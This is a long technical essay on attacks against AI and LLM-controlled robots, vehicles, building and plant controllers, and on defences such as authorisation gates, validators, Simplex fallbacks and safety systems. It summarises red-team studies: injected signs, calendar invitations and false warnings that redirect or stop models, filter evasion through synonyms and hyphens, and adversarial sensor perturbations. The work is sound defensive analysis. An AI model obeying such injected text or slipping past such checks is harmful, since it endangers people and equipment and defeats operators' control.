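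This attack is false data injection because the scans contained no instructions. A conventional obstacle-avoidance program would also have turned away from the false obstacle, so the 100% rate is weak evidence about language models in particular. The result does show that using a language model added no check of the scan against earlier scans or the camera.

### Misleading signs

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put written signs in view of the cameras on drones and vehicles. Software searched for wording and colours that worked on one set of images, and the researchers tested the signs on new images. They also printed signs for a small real vehicle with another vehicle in its way. The table gives the share of decisions that matched what the attacker wanted.

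| Decision | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on a crowded roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Car takes the attacker's chosen action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone accepts a decoy as a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Real vehicle drives on, sign on obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real vehicle drives on, sign beside route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

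InternVL2.5 made many of these mistakes even when no sign was present, so the attack caused only part of its errors. GPT-4o rarely made them when no sign was present but was more vulnerable to the signs, perhaps because it reads text better. On the original landing images, well-worded signs in plain colours fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and optimised colours raised this to about 73%. To find such a sign, an attacker has to know the model's task instructions and test many designs on the same model.

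In one test with the real vehicle, GPT-4o's output mentioned the obstacle and the collision risk. It still included a command to move, on the grounds that the sign suggested this was safe.

A car has to obey road signs, so it can't ignore all written instructions. It needs some way to tell an official sign from a sheet of paper, such as a map of where the official signs are. The sign on the decoy police car made a false claim about that vehicle and gave no order, so separating orders from data wouldn't have helped.

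### The calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant using their own accounts and household equipment. They sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, which became part of Gemini's input when the user asked about upcoming meetings. Following the instructions, Gemini waited for an ordinary reply from the user and then opened windows, switched on a boiler and controlled the lights.

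The attacker needed only the user's email address. Gemini acted as a confused deputy because it had permission to run the boiler and the sender of the invitation did not. Because of the delay, the boiler came on just after the user sent a message, with no obvious connection to the invitation.

The demonstrations show that the attack worked on real equipment, but the researchers don't give a success rate for these actions. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, detectors for injected text and stricter handling of links, so the results apply to the assistant as it was in early 2025.

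Asking the user to confirm works well in this case, because someone who has just asked about meetings will be surprised by a question about the boiler. It would be much less effective with an operator who approves forty requests a shift.

### False warnings that stop a robot

An attacker may be able to stop a robot with undisguised safety warnings. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added short warnings to the speech transcript of a simulated household robot. The warnings were phrases a person might really shout, such as an order to stop or a report of an overheating motor. Without any defence, the five most effective warnings stopped InternVL3.5 in 45% of trials, GPT-5-Nano in 70%, Gemini 3 Flash in 71% and Qwen3-VL in 84%.

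Repeating a warning added little and sometimes reduced its effect, but three different warnings stopped the models in 79 to 98% of trials. The models' explanations often described the warnings as parts of one emergency. Two alarms from independent sources are better evidence than one, but a single loudspeaker can play two different alarms, and the transcript doesn't show where they came from.

One defence was to instruct the models to treat all audio as unreliable. This reduced stops to between 2% and 30%, but Qwen3-VL often acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. It was disrupted in some way in 98% of its trials, 31.5 percentage points more than without a false warning. The instruction also reduced all four models' responses to genuine hazards to below 7%, so a robot following it would usually ignore a colleague whose hand was caught in its gripper.

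Steinberg and Gal tested single decisions and short conversations with generated images, not moving machines. The conflict they found would also exist on a real robot, because a false warning and a true one can have the same wording. A hard-wired stop button avoids much of this conflict, because people nearby can stop the robot in an emergency without relying on the language model.

### Injection rates for newer models

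Many of these experiments used small or older models, but a public competition tested stronger ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models available in late 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to hide the attack, which lowered the rates. But participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

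At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after 20 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

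How injected text reaches a model can matter as much as which model receives it. *LivePI* (2026) found that injected text in group chats worked on every model tested, while injected text in emails worked in only 2 to 20% of cases.

Newer models sometimes resist attacks better, but not reliably. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4, but 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark.

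These tests mainly involve office and software tasks, so the rate for an agent running a water plant could be higher or lower. The designer of such an agent should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what those injections can do.

### Small errors in a learned policy's inputs

A reinforcement-learning controller uses a policy, a function that turns readings into an action, so it has no written orders that could be confused with data. But when the policy is a neural network, small changes in the readings can strongly affect its output, especially if an attacker coordinates them.

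Suppose a policy sets a building's main heating valve from n temperature readings. For small false changes δ₁ to δₙ, the valve position u changes by about

Δu ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where each g is the policy's sensitivity to one reading. If the attacker can change each reading by at most ε, the largest change comes from raising the readings with a positive g and lowering the others:

|Δu| ≤ ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

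Suppose a learned controller sets a valve using 20 temperature readings. A change of 1 °C in any one reading moves the valve by 10 percentage points, up for some readings and down for others (g = ±10), and an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.2 °C (ε = 0.2). One false reading moves the valve by up to 2 points. If the attacker shifts all 20 so that their effects add up, the valve moves by 40 points, although each error is small enough to pass for sensor noise. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel and typically move the valve by about 9 points. A conventional controller that applied 10 points per degree to the average of the 20 readings would move it by only 2 points, even in the worst case.

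The attacker needs access to many readings at once, for instance through a shared gateway, and must know whether raising each reading raises or lowers the controller's output. The attacker can learn this from a copy of the policy, and may be able to learn it from a similar network they have trained, because attacks often transfer between networks. Huang, Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), where tiny changes to the screen image sharply reduced the scores of programs that had learned to play Atari games.

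A policy that chooses between a few options can switch suddenly from one to another. If a delivery van's policy scores two routes at 0.51 and 0.50, a slight error in the reported traffic can reverse the choice. This does little harm if the scores are accurate, since the routes are then almost equally good. A small false change in the input is much more harmful if it makes a blocked road score 0.9.

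More recent attacks target models that turn camera images directly into robot movements. Steinberg and Gal cite one called FreezeVLA, which used specially calculated image changes to paralyse such models in 76.2% of cases. Burbano and colleagues point out that small image changes often fail under real-world noise and changing conditions. This limitation offers little protection to a building controller that receives its readings over an unauthenticated network, because an attacker can write exact numbers there.

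Developers can train a policy on deliberately disturbed readings to make it less sensitive to them, though this usually reduces its performance somewhat. The training helps against small errors but not against replayed readings or large, consistent falsifications. Limits on the output work regardless of how the attacker chose the false readings. With the ten-point limit in Ali and colleagues' hotel system, a change of 40 points would take four cycles, or 20 minutes. The valve's range would still need a separate limit, because a rate limit only delays the change.

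A controller that keeps learning may also go on behaving wrongly after the attack has ended.

### Filters and separate channels

A filter is meant to catch injected text before it reaches the model. Dorzhiev's filter first checked for suspicious words, suspicious formatting and messages that named both zones. It sent some doubtful messages to a second language model for a decision. The filter blocked all the known attack patterns, so Dorzhiev wrote 19 disguised versions and tried each 30 times.

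Of these 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) succeeded, and all 58 used one of two versions. One version used a synonym missing from the word list and worked all 30 times. The other broke up the words with hyphens and worked 28 times. Both passed the first stage, so the second model never received them. An attacker who found the synonym would keep using it, so its 100% success rate is more useful than the average.

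The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone. Its rule would have blocked a legitimate order to carry a box from zone A to zone B. Filters like this one stop careless attackers who use familiar wording, but they miss new wording. They also miss false scans, because a scan contains no suspicious words.

Labels inside the prompt are also unreliable. Steinberg and Gal marked the operator's speech as verified and other speech as unknown. Averaged over all warnings and defences, this reduced stops from 12% to 5% for InternVL3.5, made almost no difference for GPT-5-Nano, and slightly increased stops for the other two models. Moving the operator's orders to a separate text channel worked better, with stops at 2% to 4% for all four models.

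Another option is to call the model separately for each robot. In one of Nagaraja and colleagues' tests, a single call chose the actions of two robots, and text injected into the first robot's observations affected the second in three of five runs. With separate calls, the injected text no longer affected the second robot, although the first still followed it. The researchers then rewrote the text to present the harmful action as a way to protect the food. This version reached the second robot through the robots' shared memory and caused a harmful action in one of five runs.

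A stricter design gives outside text to a model that has no tools and can only fill in fixed fields. For a cleaning order, these might be a tank number from 1 to 12 and a date. Ordinary software checks the fields and passes them to the planning model, which never receives the original text. A request to open valve 7 has no field to go in. However, injected text can still produce the wrong tank number, and the planning model won't receive useful information that has no field, such as a warning about a broken ladder.

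### Signed tasks and AuthGuard-R's two gates

In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), the operator signs a mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits and an expiry time. The language model can propose any action, but before the proposal reaches the robot, software converts it into fixed fields and records where each value came from. For example, only an operator or supervisor can set the destination, so text read by the camera can describe a closed door but can't redirect the delivery.

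The robot carries out an action only if two independent gates accept it in the current state x at time t:

execute(a) = authorised(a, M, x, t) AND safe(a, x)

Suppose a hospital robot has a signed mission to take medicine to station 101, and a notice on the wall redirects deliveries to station 103. The safety gate accepts the route to 103 because it is free of obstacles, but the authorisation gate rejects it because the signed destination is 101. The signature and a record of completed missions also prevent an attacker from altering the mission, replaying it or giving it to another robot.

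Claude Haiku 4.5 followed an injected change in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava counted only actions that contradicted the signed mission, which is exactly what the gate checks for, so this result is only evidence that the gate applies its rule correctly whichever model it is paired with. In a separate test, the gates accepted all seven harmless actions, but seven are too few to show whether the system would obstruct daily work. The researchers have not yet tested the system in a simulator or on a robot.

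Applying the two gates to the attacks described earlier gives the following likely results.

| Attack | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label sends a robot to the wrong zone | Blocked | Only the operator can set the destination |
| Invitation switches on a boiler | Blocked | A mission to read the calendar doesn't include appliances |
| Sign tells a car to drive into an obstacle | Depends on the safety gate | Driving on is part of the mission, but a separate obstacle sensor could prevent it |
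| Sign attracts a drone to a crowded roof | Probably allowed | The operator can't name a roof before the emergency |
| False scan makes a robot turn | Allowed | Turning is permitted, and a safety gate that uses the same scan will agree |
| False warning stops a robot | Allowed | The robot must always be able to stop |

The gates also enforce mistakes in the mission. In an early test, the authorisation gate accepted an unwanted return to base because the mission did not include the rule that the battery must be low. If the robot's position is false, the gate may approve an action meant for a different room.

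AuthGuard-R is therefore a good defence against changed orders, and it doesn't rely on the language model to resist them. It suits deliveries and other jobs that an operator can specify in advance, but it offers much less protection when the robot has to decide what to do from what it observes.

### Language models as plausibility checkers

Several of the attacks that pass both gates rely on false claims about the world. A capable model might notice that such a claim doesn't fit the other evidence, and some signs suggest that models do. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, false reports of a spill or an approaching child stopped the robot in only about 2% of trials, compared with 10.9% for an overheating motor. They attribute the difference to the camera image, which can disprove a spill but not a hot motor. This can't fully explain the difference, because a gas leak is also invisible, yet false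 reports of one stopped the robot in only 3.8% of trials.

Steinberg and Gal also told the models to confirm warnings with the camera. With the five most effective warnings, the stop rate fell from 71 to 13% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 70 to 10% for GPT-5-Nano and from 84 to 28% for Qwen3-VL. It rose from 45 to 71% for InternVL3.5, so the same instruction can make one model better at checking warnings and another worse.

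Visual checks can also be fragile. In an example from Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly kept a car stopped for pedestrians despite a sign directing it to proceed. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model told the car to go.

The false lidar scans are a less fair test of this ability, because the model received only a description of the scan and had no second source to compare it with. The false warnings are stronger evidence against relying on a model, because the models treated several messages from one attacker as independent confirmation. More capable models will probably reason better about physical evidence, but they won't necessarily resist manipulation better. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness to injection.

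A language model can also help build a checker without making the decisions itself, as GPT-4o did for Zhang and colleagues' detector. Once engineers have reviewed a graph of sensor relations, an attacker can't change it by adding text to a work order.

A few lines of ordinary code are better than a language model for checking a mass balance because they give the same answer every time. A model is more useful for checks that nobody has written a formula for. For example, a work order may state that a tank is empty and ready for cleaning while its outlet meter shows the town drawing 18 cubic metres an hour from it. A model could notice the contradiction even if no engineer had programmed that comparison.

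The model should get the meter readings by a route that the work order's author can't influence, and it should output only "consistent", "inconsistent" or "cannot tell". An "inconsistent" result could hold the order until an operator reviews it. The drain should not open on a "consistent" result alone, because whoever wrote a false work order may have written it to fool the model too.

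## Fallback: what the system does when it stops trusting an input

A doubtful order to clean a tank can wait for an operator's review, because the tank will still be usable a day later. But if the software stops trusting the tank's level reading, it still has to leave the fill pump on or off in the meantime, and either choice eventually causes harm.

Fallback is the mode a system enters when it no longer trusts an input or its main controller. It should bring the process to a safe state, a condition the process can stay in without harm for a stated time. The definition includes a time because few processes can stay in one condition forever.

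Whether stopping is safe depends on the equipment. A parcel conveyor can stand still for days, but a stopped oven conveyor will burn the bread on it. Heating can stop for some hours in winter before pipes might freeze. A ship keeps moving long after its engine stops, and it steers poorly without the propeller pushing water past the rudder, so a crew that distrusts its satellite position near a shoal is usually safer slowing down and navigating by radar and depth sounder. A cooling plant for computers may have no safe way to stop unless the computers stop too.

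### Six fallbacks on one tank

The five-metre tank from the earlier examples holds 3.0 m of water. Its level rises 0.9 m an hour when the pump is on and falls at the same rate when the pump is off. The table shows what happens if the site stops trusting an AI controller that has been choosing the set point.

| Fallback | What happens on the tank | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The pump stays on or off, as it was | 2.2 hours if on, 3.3 hours if off |
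| Substitute an estimate | The PLC calculates the level from the flow meters | About 42 hours if the outflow reading is 5% too high |
| Fixed default set point | The PLC holds 3.0 m | No fixed limit if the level sensor is right |
| Conventional automation | Engineers' rules choose the set point by time of day | No fixed limit if the level sensor is right |
| Manual control | Somebody reads a dipstick and switches the pump | As long as somebody comes every three to four hours |
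| Shutdown | The pump stays off | 3.3 hours, then the town has no water |

A default set point and conventional automation are good choices when only the AI is suspect. If the level sensor's reading is false, they are no better than the AI, because the PLC will hold the false reading at 3.0 m. The site then needs an estimate, a second gauge or a person. The estimate relies on the flow meters, so an attacker who can also falsify their readings can control the estimate.

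Holding the last value suits slow processes with a steady load. Suppose a heating valve is set to keep a building at 21 °C when it is −5 °C outside. If the valve stays there and the outdoor temperature drops to −15 °C, the building cools towards 11 °C but takes about 46 hours to reach 15 °C. However, the attack may already have changed the last value. If a lamp under the thermostat has made the controller close the valve, holding that position leaves the heating off. Software should therefore return to a value from before the first failed check, and from well before it if the attack may have been slow.

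Conventional building automation can often work without room thermostats. For example, a heating curve sets the radiator water temperature from the outdoor temperature alone. This wastes some energy on sunny days, but a false thermostat reading has no effect on the heating curve.

### The time budget

A building without heating loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Its temperature after t hours is

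T(t) = T_out + (T₀ − T_out) e^(−t/τ)

where T₀ is the starting temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and τ the time constant, which is larger for heavy, well-insulated buildings. Take a building at 21 °C with −5 °C outside and a time constant of 50 hours. It reaches 15 °C after

t = 50 × ln(26 / 20) = 13.1 hours

and 5 °C after about 48 hours. Pipes in outside walls get colder than the average room, so 5 °C is a sensible lower limit.

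If the heating stops at 18:00 on a Friday in an empty school, the building cools to 15 °C by about 07:00 on Saturday and to 5 °C by Sunday evening. Those first thirteen hours are enough time to call a technician, but only if the alarm reaches somebody.

Recovery also takes time. If the heating at full power can keep the building at most 40 °C warmer than the outside air, warming it from 15 back to 21 °C takes 50 × ln(20 / 14), or about 18 hours. By 1 a.m. on Sunday, the empty school has cooled to about 9 °C and needs 31 hours to warm up. The heating must restart then if the school has to be at 21 °C by 8 a.m. on Monday, even though the building would not reach 5 °C for about another 17 hours.

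Data halls have far less time than the building in the example, which takes about 13 hours to reach 15 °C. ES Magazine's *The heat is on but the CRACs are off* describes a computer model of an air-cooled hall that loses power while batteries keep the servers running. At a load of 150 watts per square foot, the air entering the servers passed 100 °F (38 °C) after about 30 seconds without airflow. At 50 watts per square foot, the hall stayed within its permitted range.

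Liquid cooling can shorten the time further. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) estimates how long servers have after a coolant pump fails before their processors slow down, switch themselves off or suffer damage. Servers cooled by cold plates, which carry liquid over the chips, have only seconds if the coolant stays liquid and about 30 to 60 seconds if it boils. Servers immersed in a tank of liquid have minutes. Emergency generators can take up to a minute to start, so the coolant pumps may need battery power even where fans in an older hall did not.

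The condition for any fallback is that

t_detect + t_decide + t_switch < t_harm

where the terms are the time to notice the false input, choose a response, put it into effect and reach the first harm. For the school, a person can do the deciding. For a hall with cold plates, detection alone may use up the budget, so the cooling has to keep running whatever the software currently believes about the temperature.

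Cooling failures in 2026 caused long disruptions without any reported attack. ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026) describes how the chillers of a hospital data centre in Portsmouth failed during a June heatwave. The failure disrupted digital services, and the hospital postponed some appointments. A month later, a power and cooling failure affected part of Google's cloud in the Netherlands for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026).

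### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the process. A decision module monitors the process and, when necessary, switches to a safe controller that is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

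The safe controller may do very little. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that it typically simply halts the system or uses classical control. In the aircraft system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, the safe controller rolls the plane and pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. The complex controller in such a design can also be a human pilot.

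The system has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the process safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safe controller can keep the process within the limits from that point on. A vehicle travelling at full speed half a metre from a wall is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

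*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) works this out for a rover whose safe controller only brakes. From speed v, with a maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

A warehouse vehicle moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2.0 m to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.2 m before the next check. The module should switch to the fallback as soon as the nearest obstacle is less than 2.2 m away.

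This rule fails if the decision module reads the same false sensor as the AI. Suppose an attacker adds 3 m to every distance the lidar reports. When the vehicle hits a rack at full speed, the lidar still reports 3.0 m, so the module never switches. The braking-distance proof is correct but assumes a correct distance. The slow attack on the small tank defeats the rule in the same way, because the reported level stays at 1.00 m while the water rises to the rim. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

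The decision module therefore needs its own measurement of the process. This could come from an ultrasonic sensor wired directly to the brake circuit on the vehicle, or from the float switch on the tank. Identical copies of a learned component also tend to fail together, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives as a related reason to use different algorithms or types of sensor. To protect against an attacker, the different sensors also need separate paths to the module, for the same reasons as any second gauge.

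An attacker can also use a false reading to trigger the switch to the safe controller. If a lidar falsely reports an obstacle 1 m ahead in an empty aisle, the safe controller takes over and brakes. Simplex limits the harm from a bad controller well, but its decision to switch can't be more accurate than the readings it is based on.

### Validators for a model's proposals

Simplex monitors the process and takes over late, whereas a validator checks each proposed action before any equipment receives it. Validators suit language models because these models propose actions infrequently and in a form that software can read.

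Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, apply this to process plants that have developed a fault, such as a blocked pipe. The model proposes a recovery action a, and a separate program V judges it:

z = V(x, a, K, M)

Here x is the state of the plant, K is a database of its equipment and rules, and M is a model of how the plant behaves. If z is "accept", the plant carries out the action. If not, the program sends the reason for the rejection back to the language model, which tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed in advance. The conventional controllers keep running throughout.

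The validator can be symbolic or simulation-based. A symbolic validator checks whether the named valve exists and whether the plant is allowed to switch from its current mode to the proposed one. This takes almost no compute, so the model can have many attempts. But a symbolic validator would accept a target of 40 °C for a reactor that can't get below 55 °C with its cooling already at maximum. A simulation would reject that target because the simulated temperature never reaches it. Each simulation takes longer, so the model can have only a few attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the model which limit it broke and by how much, because it then needs fewer attempts.

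The tutorial recommends conventional software over a language model when a short list of rules already covers the faults or the plant has to react within milliseconds. Slow supervisory tasks can allow tens of seconds for each decision, which is enough for a model in the cloud. The tutorial provides two simulated plants for testing the design but reports no success rates, so there is no evidence yet about how often recovery works.

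*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system on recorded data from the SWaT treatment plant. Whenever a forecasting model predicted a tank level above 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed three ways to drain the tank. Software subtracted each proposed drain from the forecast and chose the one that gave the lowest peak level. A decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, and no physically invalid action got through.

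The system prevented a forecast breach of the limit in 5 of 15 trials. Seven of the other ten had no forecast breach to prevent, so five out of eight is a fairer result. Two other forecasting models prevented four and two breaches, but the comparison means little because the researchers judged each model by its own forecast. The model that prevented four breaches had predicted only those four.

The more serious problem is that the validator forecast the level from the same readings that the researchers had falsified. In one type of attack, they imitated a biased sensor by adding 100 mm to the reading over time. A system that responds by opening the drain removes real water because of a false level. The experiment counts this as a success because it measured the forecast level and did not simulate a tank with a true level. The published algorithm also checks only the highest forecast level,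 so it does not reject a response for draining too much. Its limits allow a drain of 60 mm per time step for up to 50 steps, or 3,000 mm in total, from a tank that normally holds 500 to 800 mm.

Limits on an AI's output therefore have to cover the total change as well as the size and speed of each one. For the drain, a rule could forbid any action that takes the tank below 500 mm according to a separate gauge. The software also needs a rule for orders outside the limits, which it can either clamp (replace with the nearest permitted value) or reject. If an AI orders 40 °C for a classroom with a permitted maximum of 23 °C, clamping still heats the room to the maximum because of an absurd order. Rejecting the order and keeping the previous set point is safer, and three rejections in an hour would be a good reason to enter fallback.

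For heating and ventilation, the evidence supports keeping language models behind such limits. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and judged none of the systems ready for use. It rated three as close and 63 as suitable only for research. Four studies had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. One study found that a model's recommendations varied from run to run. Neubauer and colleagues favour supervised uses, such as a model that advises staff while a conventional physics-based controller runs the equipment.

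### Google's cooling system and what followed

Google put most of these ideas into practice years before language models reached industrial control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that directly controlled the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings that should use the least energy. The system replaced one that only made recommendations, which operators found too laborious to carry out by hand.

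Google listed eight safeguards for its AI cooling control system. The AI discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked them again on arrival. Monitoring ran continuously, as did communication between the cloud and the site. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could take over at any time. Google also gave up some savings by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, but the system still cut the energy needed for cooling by about 30% on average.

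These are good defences against a mistaken AI and a lost connection, but none of the eight verifies that the sensor readings are true. If both the cloud and the local system receive a false reading of 22 °C from a hot room, an order to reduce cooling passes both checks.

Data centres have since become harder to control safely. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, learned controllers now also assign the heaviest work to the computers with the best cooling. A false temperature reading can then send more work to a machine that is already too hot. But the system also gains a fallback, because reducing the computing work reduces the heat at its source. Davis (2026), in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance*, writes that liquid cooling has spread faster than standards and good practice for running it. A five-minute AI cycle is far too slow to protect servers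 that overheat in seconds, so a local controller has to do that.

Opening all the cooling valves is not always a safe fallback. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six racks of servers that share one pumping unit with a fixed maximum flow. If every valve opens fully, the hottest rack may get less coolant than it needs. Opening a valve too fast can also cause a pressure surge that overstresses the pipes. The fallback therefore needs to give each rack a fixed share of the flow and limit how fast the valves move.

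### Triton and the last layer of protection

A safety instrumented system consists of separate sensors, logic and actuators that bring a process to a safe state when the process passes a set limit. In a refinery, it might shut off a furnace's fuel when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the main control system's commands. It should still work after an AI controller, its validator and the operators have all accepted false inputs.

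In 2017 intruders attacked this layer at a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, altered the program in the memory of Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. The indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute, of taking part, and alleges that the attackers wanted the plant to operate unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut the refinery down twice.

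*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attackers were in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They got that far because the company hadn't properly separated the safety network from the rest and the controllers were in a state that allowed reprogramming. The malware was disguised as the manufacturer's own program for reading the safety system's logs. A check inside the controllers prevented a worse outcome by halting the process when their code failed validation.

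The specialists who supported the safety system at first thought the shutdowns were a technical failure. The company called in security experts only after repeated failures. If a plant restarts after the first unexplained trip, the attacker gets another attempt, and the next version of the malware might not cause a fault.

Separation therefore has to cover the network, the engineering laptops and the right to change the program, as well as the sensors. After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended removing the key from the controller's mode switch and showing operators an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode. It also warned against connecting a laptop that has been on any other network without cleaning it first. The group behind Triton was still targeting energy companies in 2022, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure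 Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

An AI controller can benefit from reading the safety system's status, but it should not be able to change a trip limit or switch off a trip. The 2026 intruders who disabled automatic shutdowns did so in ordinary PLCs, where the shutdown logic was in the same program as everything else. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend protection that contains no software, such as pressure relief valves and trips built from relays. These are less flexible than a programmable system, but an attacker can't reprogram them over a network.

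### If the attacker wants a shutdown

An attacker who can't make the plant explode may settle for stopping it, and any check that triggers a shutdown gives them a way to do so. The Triton malware stopped a refinery twice, even though its developers failed to do what they intended. False warnings also stopped household robots. A site that shuts down whenever a reading looks odd may lose more to false alarms than to attacks.

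The objection rules out shutdown as the only response, but it is much weaker against fallback in general, because most fallbacks are cheap. Suppose a data centre's cooling uses 1 megawatt under AI control. If the AI saves 30%, as Google's did, the same cooling would use about 1.43 megawatts under conventional rules. A day in fallback then wastes about 10 megawatt-hours, or roughly $800 at $80 per megawatt-hour, so an attacker who can cause only that gains little. The system should therefore move to more costly responses only as the evidence against an input gets stronger.

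| Evidence on the five-metre tank | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| The level reading fails one check | Freeze the AI's set point, compare with the pressure gauge and alert the operator | Almost none |
| The level sensor and the gauge keep disagreeing | Run the pump on the estimate from the flow meters and send somebody to look | One visit |
| The float switch trips at 4.5 m | Cut the pump's power at once | A few hours to find the fault before the tank runs dry |

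The second source can be a gauge on a separate path or a person at the tank. A site can wait an hour or so for confirmation at the tank, but the data hall with cold plates can't wait at all, so its first response has to be harmless if wrong, such as moving computing work elsewhere.

A safety instrumented system should shut the process down without waiting for confirmation when it detects that the process has passed a hard limit. If a float switch needed agreement from a level sensor, an attacker could block the shutdown by falsifying the level sensor. Safety engineers often use three sensors and shut the process down when any two pass the limit, so one false sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. An attacker would have to falsify two sensors, so the sensors also need separate signal paths.

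Researchers have also tried to make the system switch to the safe controller less often. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions an earlier variant in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one, which learns to avoid situations that cause a switch. This reduces unnecessary fallbacks caused by clumsy control, but not those an attacker causes deliberately.

### Returning to normal

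If a system returns to AI control as soon as the readings look normal, an attacker can alternate between true and false readings to make the equipment switch modes every few minutes, which wears out pumps and valves. A minimum stay in fallback prevents this. If the minimum is 30 minutes and a person has to approve the return after the third fallback in a day, the attacker can force only three fallbacks before a person gets involved, instead of hundreds a day.

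The minimum also has to be longer than the time the process takes to settle. In the hall that ES Magazine describes, the fans and pumps restart 30 seconds after the power fails, and the cold water left in the pipes restores full cooling for one to five minutes. The chillers are still starting, so warm water then arrives and the temperature climbs again. Full cooling returns only after eight and a half minutes. Software that handed control back when the temperature first fell would do so while the chillers were still starting.

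Before restarting after an unexplained shutdown, the site should compare the programs in its PLCs and safety system with copies stored offline, even if readings look normal. This check might have exposed the malware at the Saudi refinery after the first shutdown. The site should also replace any key or password that an attacker may have used.

An AI controller that learns continuously may have trained on the false readings. The site should therefore restore the weights saved before the first suspicious reading and clear the training set of data recorded since then. The restored controller can run in shadow mode for a day while staff compare its advice with the conventional controller's actions.

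The transfer should be gradual. A limit on valve movements, like the one in the hotel system, gives the operator time to stop the transfer if the temperature moves the wrong way.

### Keeping people able to take over

Manual control depends on practice more than any other fallback, and operators lose that practice when the AI works well. Operators at the Fadhili gas plant intervened much less after the AI took over. After several years, some of the staff on a shift may never have run the process by hand. If an attack forced them to take over, they would have to learn during the attack, using displays they can't trust.

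There may also be too few operators for manual control. To keep the level in the five-metre tank between 1.0 and 4.5 m, someone has to switch the pump about every 3.9 hours. If each visit takes half an hour including the drive, one person can look after seven such tanks. A district with twelve tanks needs two people at all hours, or six to eight over a day of three or four shifts once breaks are included. A utility with three operators can't use manual control for more than a day or so, even if its emergency plan calls for longer.

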